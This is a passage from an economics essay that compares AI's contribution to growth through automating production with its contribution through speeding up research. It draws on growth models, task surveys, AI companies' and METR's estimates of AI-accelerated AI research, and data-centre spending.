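| 10% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 21% |

Faster research adds only about 1.5 percentage points to growth if companies never automate another task, because better machines don't help with the work that only people do. It adds 8.5 points if automation continues at the rate for business as a whole. Continued automation adds 0.8 points when research grows slowly and nearly 8 when research grows fast. Each channel therefore greatly increases the effect of the other, and most of the growth in the bottom row would disappear if either were missing.

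The economy approaches these rates over many decades, so they don't show which channel adds more in the 2030s. The model also treats better machines as a result of research. If a company learned to improve its robots by using them, the model would count that gain as coming from new ideas, even though it came from production.

### The years to 2030

The most direct comparison for the near future is in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from The Anthropic Institute, which is part of Amodei's company. The paper models AI doing cognitive work in production while also speeding up research, and compares the results with an economy without AI. It does not assign probabilities to its three scenarios.

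| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Labour productivity gain from faster research |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | well under 1% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | well under 1% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | well under 1% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows at 15 percent a year. Even so, research accounts for less than 4 percent of the gain. Korinek and colleagues call this surprising and give two main reasons. Physical tasks hold back research even when AI does the thinking, and new ideas take years to have their full effect.

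Korinek and colleagues also say that their figure for research is probably too low, because the model omits some of the ways research and automation speed each other up. The earlier calculation of delays supports this. It showed that doubling yearly research overnight would raise TFP by about 4.5 percent after four years, so an effect well under 1 percent implies that AI falls far short of doubling research effort, or raises it only near the end of the period. If AI doubled research effort in 2027, research would add several times as much as they find. It would still add far less than production in the extreme scenario, but it could match production in the modest one.

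### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement about total growth comes from the elasticity of substitution. Suppose AI does unlimited work on tasks that now account for half of income, while everything else stays the same. Output quadruples with Davidson's elasticity of 0.67, doubles with Korinek and Suh's 0.5, and rises by only 35 percent with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because a review of many studies found about that value for the elasticity between capital and labour. They argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower still, because the capital-labour figure also includes companies' ability to automate more tasks when prices change. They also note that computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of income paid for computers in American business has fallen from about 4.3 to 3 percent. This is what one would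 expect if plentiful computing can't easily substitute for other inputs. But the evidence comes from computers that needed people to operate them, and AI that can run a whole project might replace people more easily.

A low elasticity slows both channels, so which one is larger depends more on how much of production can be automated. If machines can do every essential task, including building more machines, production can grow very fast without new ideas. If some tasks always need people, adding machines stops helping, and growth eventually depends on research that makes those people more productive. In Jones and Tonetti's example, machines do 95 percent of tasks. Output ends up several times higher, but growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the other 5 percent.

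Predicted growth also depends on the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti base that pace on history and find that growth accelerates slowly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts their result with the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues described earlier, in which AI can take over tasks fast enough for growth to explode.

The models also cover different periods, which explains why two of the three papers Korinek co-wrote reach such different results. In one, research adds almost nothing because the model stops in 2030, and four years is little time to add to the stock of ideas. In the other, which follows the economy until most work is automated, research helps cause an explosion in growth because new ideas and new machines have several decades to build on each other.

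| Model | Channels included | Stronger channel early | Stronger channel late | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Korinek | Production and research, separately and together | Production | Production, or research if land is scarce | Machines can replace people throughout production |
| Korinek and Suh | Production and generic research | Production | Production, with some help from research | Machines eventually do nearly all production tasks |
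| *GATE* | Production and AI research | Can't compare production with generic research | Can't compare production with generic research | Only AI technology improves |
| Jones and Tonetti | Production and generic research, automated together | No separate figures | Each multiplies the other | Tasks are poor substitutes, and machines improve much faster than people |
| Korinek and colleagues | Production and generic research | Production | Model ends in 2030 | Physical tasks hold back research |
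| Besiroglu and colleagues | Research only | No comparison | No comparison | Deep learning makes all research more capital-intensive |

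## Which work AI has automated first, and what it has added

How much AI adds to growth through production or research depends on how much of the work it does in each, so it matters which work it automates first. In an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett predict that AI will automate a large share of work in many industries before it can do everything a researcher does, and that science will speed up greatly only after that. Their critics expect AI research to be among the first work automated.

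Automating generic research adds as much to growth as automating production only if the automated share of research is about 2.2 times the automated share of production. If AI automates ordinary jobs first, the ratio is unlikely to get near 2.2 while AI is transforming the economy.

### What a medical scientist does

Erdil and Barnett argue that abstract reasoning, which current AI is good at, makes up less than half of a scientist's job. They guessed that six of the 14 tasks an official American survey lists for medical scientists need only linguistic, logical or mathematical ability: standardising drug dosages, teaching, writing articles, writing grant applications, and two kinds of consulting. Only one of the six is among the five most important tasks. The other eight tasks include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes.

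Weighted by the survey's ratings of each task's importance, the six tasks make up 40 percent of the job. An AI that did 40 percent of a scientist's work would greatly change how research gets done, though it would fall far short of replacing the scientist.

Several of the guesses could easily be reversed. Erdil and Barnett answered no for planning and directing studies, developing research methods and investigating the causes of disease, all of which involve a lot of reading, design and analysis. Counting those three as reasoning raises the share to 62 percent. However, teaching laboratory procedures to technicians probably requires someone to demonstrate them, and removing that task from the original six lowers the share to 33 percent.

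They also used GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they need only reasoning, complex use of a computer, or someone to be present. They concluded that much of research involves physical work or long, independent projects. The labels come from one model and short task descriptions, so they aren't much better than guesses. Computer use is likely to limit AI for less time than physical work, because better software can overcome it, whereas preparing a tissue sample takes a robot or a person.

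AI can speed up research a good deal before it can do all of a researcher's job. Erdil and Barnett argue that by the time AI can coordinate with colleagues, run a project for months and carry out experiments, it will also be able to do most routine jobs. That is plausible, but those are the last of a researcher's tasks that AI will learn to do.

### Why AI research could go early

AI research is done entirely on a computer, and critics of the essay think it is unusually easy to automate even compared with other such work. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so handing their work to AI can save money even while AI is expensive to run. Research also tolerates failure, because one excellent idea makes up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be consistently reliable. Few rules require a person to do the work. AI companies also understand their own field better than any other, and can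 train AI on years of records of how their staff write code.

The higher a worker's salary, the smaller the productivity gain needed to justify the same spending on AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the typical researcher there was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, or about $4,000 per working day, $600 of AI a day pays for itself if it makes that researcher 15 percent more productive. For an office worker who costs $50,000 a year, or $200 a day, it would have to quadruple output.

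This advantage won't last long if AI keeps getting cheaper. If software efficiency triples every year and prices fall to match, AI that costs $600 today will cost about $22 in three years, and the office worker will need to become only 11 percent more productive.

AI companies also keep more of the benefit of their research than most firms do, because they can use a better training method in the products they sell. They therefore have a stronger incentive to use AI in their research than companies in other fields, where weak incentives hold back its use.

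### How much of AI research AI does

Until recently, no list of AI researchers' tasks was detailed enough to track how much of the work AI was doing. The American government's survey lists tasks for computer scientists, but they are as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions involving computers. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposed a list of more than 60 tasks, from deciding what to work on to watching a training run for faults. Each task gets a rating from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result.

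Anthropic applied this scale to its own work, using Slack messages and other internal documents, and found that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and that no area Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

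The rise from 1 to 26 percent may have been less sudden than it looks. If Claude was already close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have been enough for it to lead many of them at once. The ratings also depend on judgement. Epoch AI calls its own "quite subjective", and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to assess work done by AI is risky.

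Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer) ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

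AI agents still need supervision. When they successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once in more than half of cases. Agents mostly write code, fix technical problems and monitor experiments. High-level planning makes up a tiny part of the text they produce, but this understates its importance because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence.

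Some less formal evidence is persuasive. OpenAI's researchers used to bring broken experiments to colleagues at regular office hours, but attendance has fallen and one team has stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI also found that each researcher was running more experiments than ever, though its computing power had also grown a lot, so AI can't explain the whole increase. The company expects research to speed up by less than these figures suggest, because its researchers will spend more and more of their time on the tasks that AI does worst.

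### Has progress doubled?

A more direct test is whether AI research produces better AI faster than it used to. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, describes a threshold for this in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

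In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Mowshowitz lists Anthropic's later estimates of the speed-up as at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in that for Haiku 5.5. METR's own estimate in November was 1.9 times. Part of the rise in these estimates comes from adding newer, unreleased models to the data, so it doesn't mean that research sped up by a quarter in six weeks.

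On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (filing quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. So Anthropic expects a doubling but doesn't claim to have observed one from its current models.

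METR is less cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra, who didn't see the unpublished evidence, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for doubled progress.

Infobae reports that METR raises two ways the comparison could make AI look better than it is. Anthropic's index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI improves fastest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can do little to settle the matter without the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR also needs Anthropic's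 permission for any access.

METR takes no payment from AI companies for these assessments, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though it accepts free use of their models. Its researchers also seem to have changed their minds. Mowshowitz writes that they hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result deserves a little more trust because it surprised the people reporting it, but it still rests only on partly secret data from one company.

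### AI's share of progress at Anthropic

A rough calculation from METR's estimates suggests that AI does not yet add more than people do, except at the high end of METR's range. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the gain is 0.9. METR attributes about 80 percent of that gain to AI, or 0.72, which is 38 percent of the current pace. AI's share is 18 percent at the low end of the range, where the pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 53 percent at the high end, where it is 3 times.

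That leaves about 62 percent for everything else, including more researchers, more computing power for experiments and larger training runs. In the earlier example where experiments have a weight of 30 percent, growth in the number of researchers accounts for about a third of the research growth that doesn't come from AI. Here, new researchers would account for at most a fifth of all progress, so AI would already add more than they do, but less than new researchers and new chips together.

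This comparison is looser than the one behind the overtaking points, because a single jump in research effort also speeds up progress for a while, even if nothing grows afterwards. METR's 80 percent is also a guess. But unlike the overtaking points, this calculation doesn't require knowing the automated share.

### Why the laboratories' figures don't give the automated share

The automated share, f, weights tasks by the wages people once earned for them, whereas Anthropic's 26 percent describes the company's current mix of work. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equal tasks, and AI takes over ten of them and does ten times as much work on each as people did. AI then does 100 units of work and people do 90, so AI does 53 percent of the work although f is only 0.10.

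Partial automation makes the figure even harder to interpret, because a person still supervises the tasks Claude leads, and Claude does an unknown share of the work on tasks where it collaborates. The next table shows what Anthropic's figures would imply for f under different assumptions about Claude's share of each kind of task. It ignores the change in the mix of work.

| Part done by Claude when it leads | Part done by Claude when it collaborates | Implied automated share |
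|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0.13 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.26 |
| 80% | 30% | 0.40 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.58 |

The overtaking points calculated earlier for software research range from about 0.13 to 0.53, depending mostly on whether chip spending counts as human investment. Anthropic's figures are consistent with almost any position in that range, so we can't tell from them whether the company has passed its overtaking point.

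OpenAI's hours help with a different part of the calculation. When AI is a poor substitute for people, the overtaking point depends on how much work AI does on each of its tasks compared with what people do on theirs. If an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's, that ratio is

3.1 × (1 − f) / f

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.67 and the middle case for recent growth rates, the overtaking point is then about 0.30. An agent's hour may be worth much less than a person's, for example if the agent repeats failed attempts, or much more, since agents read and write faster. If it is worth a tenth of a person's hour, the overtaking point is 0.16. If it is worth ten of a person's hours, the point rises to 0.48, because extra work on the same tasks adds less and less.

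### What a count of code can show

Code is the easiest output to count. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that checking code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude now writes it faster than people can check it.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has worked out what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output could mean for its researchers, though colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed amount of code, eliminating coding time would let a researcher complete only twice as many projects, which would only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise would therefore mean that researchers are using more code per project, perhaps to test ideas that weren't worth coding before.

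Those extra tests have some value, but less than the first ones. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, an eightfold rise in code makes researchers 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. At an elasticity of 0.67, the gain is nearly the same, because coding must have become 13 or 14 times as productive, instead of 8 times, to explain the same rise in code. Neither estimate accounts for the computing power that the extra experiments need.

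People's estimates of their own productivity aren't a good substitute for measuring it. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys asking for such estimates, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative response.

### Science outside the AI companies

In other sciences, AI has progressed furthest in work that can be done entirely on a computer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which AI receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that AI recently helped settle a mathematics problem that had been open for 87 years.

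AI has added much less to laboratory science. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the list of AI discoveries confirmed by experiment as short, and mentions Google's AI Co-Scientist, which researchers validated in three areas of biomedicine. In 2025 a system from the company Sakana produced the first fully AI-generated paper to pass peer review at a workshop, but the paper was about machine learning, not laboratory science.

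Erdil and Barnett's labels predict roughly this pattern for medical scientists, with AI writing the article but not preparing the sample. The list could also be short partly because confirming a discovery takes longer than proposing one. Nobody seems to have published anything like Anthropic's index for biology or materials science, so the automated share of generic research is even less certain than that of AI research.

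### Ordinary jobs

AI does not yet do a large part of office work, which suggests that ordinary jobs are not being automated first. OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on realistic tasks from many occupations, written with the help of hundreds of experts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reported in February that GPT-5.2 had reached the level of those experts, yet AI's effect on the economy remained muted. Test tasks need clear instructions and a result that someone can grade, and a lot of office work has neither.

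An Epoch AI staff member tested AI on messier work by giving it three tasks from his own job, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each.

| Task | What happened | Even chance of success by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for the GATE model | The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from data provided | So many small errors after two rounds of comments that he preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
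| Copy a finished article to two websites | AI copied the main text to one site and made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The last task was the dullest of the three and takes a person about two hours. It is also the closest to the routine office work that Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over before research. Epoch AI cites METR's finding that when AI has to work by looking at a screen, the tasks it can complete are 40 to 100 times shorter. A system that can handle a five-hour programming task might therefore manage only a few minutes of clicking through websites.

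Three tasks from one person's job are very weak evidence, and the systems he used are now at least nine months old. He gave them a 5 to 10 percent chance of succeeding by the end of 2026, and AI has improved quickly since. Still, the test points to a weakness in Erdil and Barnett's ordering. Many ordinary jobs depend on skilled computer use more than AI research does, because a programmer can give AI direct access to the code instead of having it work through the screen. Erdil and Barnett assumed AI would master this skill on the way to replacing researchers, after AI had spread through ordinary jobs.

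In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic estimated how much of each occupation Claude could do, giving more weight to important tasks and to tasks at which Claude usually succeeded. Data entry keyers and database architects were among the most exposed. These jobs differ greatly in pay and training, but both mainly involve working with structured information. Claude did worse on tasks that take people longer.

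This measure is closer to f than the laboratories' figures are, because it adjusts for success and for each task's importance. But it estimates what Claude can do, whereas f depends on what employers have it do. It also weights tasks by their importance within an occupation. To get f for the whole economy, someone would have to weight each occupation by its total wages and find out how many employers had given these tasks to Claude.

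Ordinary use of AI is easiest to see in software. The Next Web reports that GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, was receiving 275 million saved changes a week by mid-2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made 2.6 million a week in public projects, or 4.5 percent of the public total. These are counts of activity, and a company can save twice as many changes without selling more software or improving it.

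So far, AI has taken over programming faster than either research or ordinary work overall. Programming belongs to the research channel when an AI company's staff use it to train a better model, and to the production channel when a bank's staff use it to improve the bank's website. AI companies sped up because so much of their research is programming. The critics were right to expect that, while Erdil and Barnett have so far been right about the laboratory sciences. Their forecast that AI would automate a large share of ordinary work before research sped up greatly looks doubtful for AI research, if METR's findings hold up.

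Erdil and Barnett could still be right about the complete takeover of research, since Anthropic found no area of its work in which AI was fully autonomous. But AI sped up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, a possibility their argument hardly considers. In 2025 they pointed out that better programming tools had never led to an explosion of scientific progress, and took this as a sign that other tasks would hold research back. The tools improved greatly over the following year, so that evidence is now much weaker for AI research.

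### Data centres raise GDP before AI does any work

AI's largest effect on GDP at present may come from capital spending on chips and buildings, which is approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion. Epoch AI's figures suggest that this spending has grown by 70 percent in a year, which would be an increase of about $410 billion, or nearly 0.4 percent of world output. GDP includes the chips and buildings when suppliers deliver them, even if the chips are never used.

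This boost belongs to neither channel, because it doesn't come from AI doing any tasks. A boom in building hotels would raise GDP in the same way. The boost also probably adds less than 0.4 percent, since some of the money goes to higher prices, and some of the electricians who wire data centres would otherwise have worked on other projects.

The boost lasts only while spending keeps rising. If companies spent another $1 trillion the following year, data centre spending would contribute as much to GDP as before but nothing to its growth. If spending fell back to $590 billion, the drop would subtract about 0.4 percentage points from growth, even though the world would have more AI chips than ever.

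Imports also affect how much an investment adds to a single country's GDP. Suppose an American company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on chips made in Taiwan. Investment rises by $100 million, but statisticians subtract the imports, so American GDP rises by only $40 million. Reports that count the whole $100 million towards American growth overstate the contribution by a factor of 2.5.

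Chips also wear out or become obsolete. If a trillion dollars' worth of chips lasts five years, companies have to spend about $200 billion a year to replace them. GDP includes that spending too, although it doesn't increase the world's computing power.

The production channel starts when the chips start running AI. If the American company rents its data centre to an insurer, and the insurer settles more claims with the same staff, output rises again, this time because of the work AI does.

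### Looking for AI in the productivity statistics

The official figures can't yet show how much AI has added. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest accounts of total factor productivity end in 2024, when AI led almost none of the research at Anthropic and had little effect on most other work. Newer data on output per hour will come out before a full breakdown of the sources of growth, but by themselves they won't separate the effect of AI from the effects of data-centre construction, changes in the workforce or the business cycle.

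Even a fairly large effect would take several years to detect. Suppose that by the end of 2026 AI does 2 percent of cognitive tasks in production, doing as much work on each as people did, and that the people it replaces all move to other tasks. With Davidson's weights and the same stock of machines, output would be 1 percent higher. Spread over two years, that gain would add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as much as all research has added in recent decades. But short-run changes in hours worked can hide an effect of that size, as they did in the pandemic figures for firms' own research.

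The effect of AI in research would be even harder to detect. If AI also did 2 percent of the cognitive tasks in generic research, on the same terms, yearly research would rise by about 1.4 percent. With the delays described earlier, TFP would be less than 0.1 percent higher after five years. Both sides of the dispute should therefore expect no visible effect from research in 2026, so the lack of one doesn't count against Amodei or Hassabis.

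Investors expect AI to do far more work soon than it does now. To recover $1 trillion of spending a year, AI companies and their customers must eventually gain more than $1 trillion a year from AI. That is about 2 percent of what the world pays for cognitive labour. If AI did the same work at half the price, it would have to take over at least 4 percent of that labour to produce that gain. Investors' spending is some evidence that the production channel will become large, but they could be wrong.
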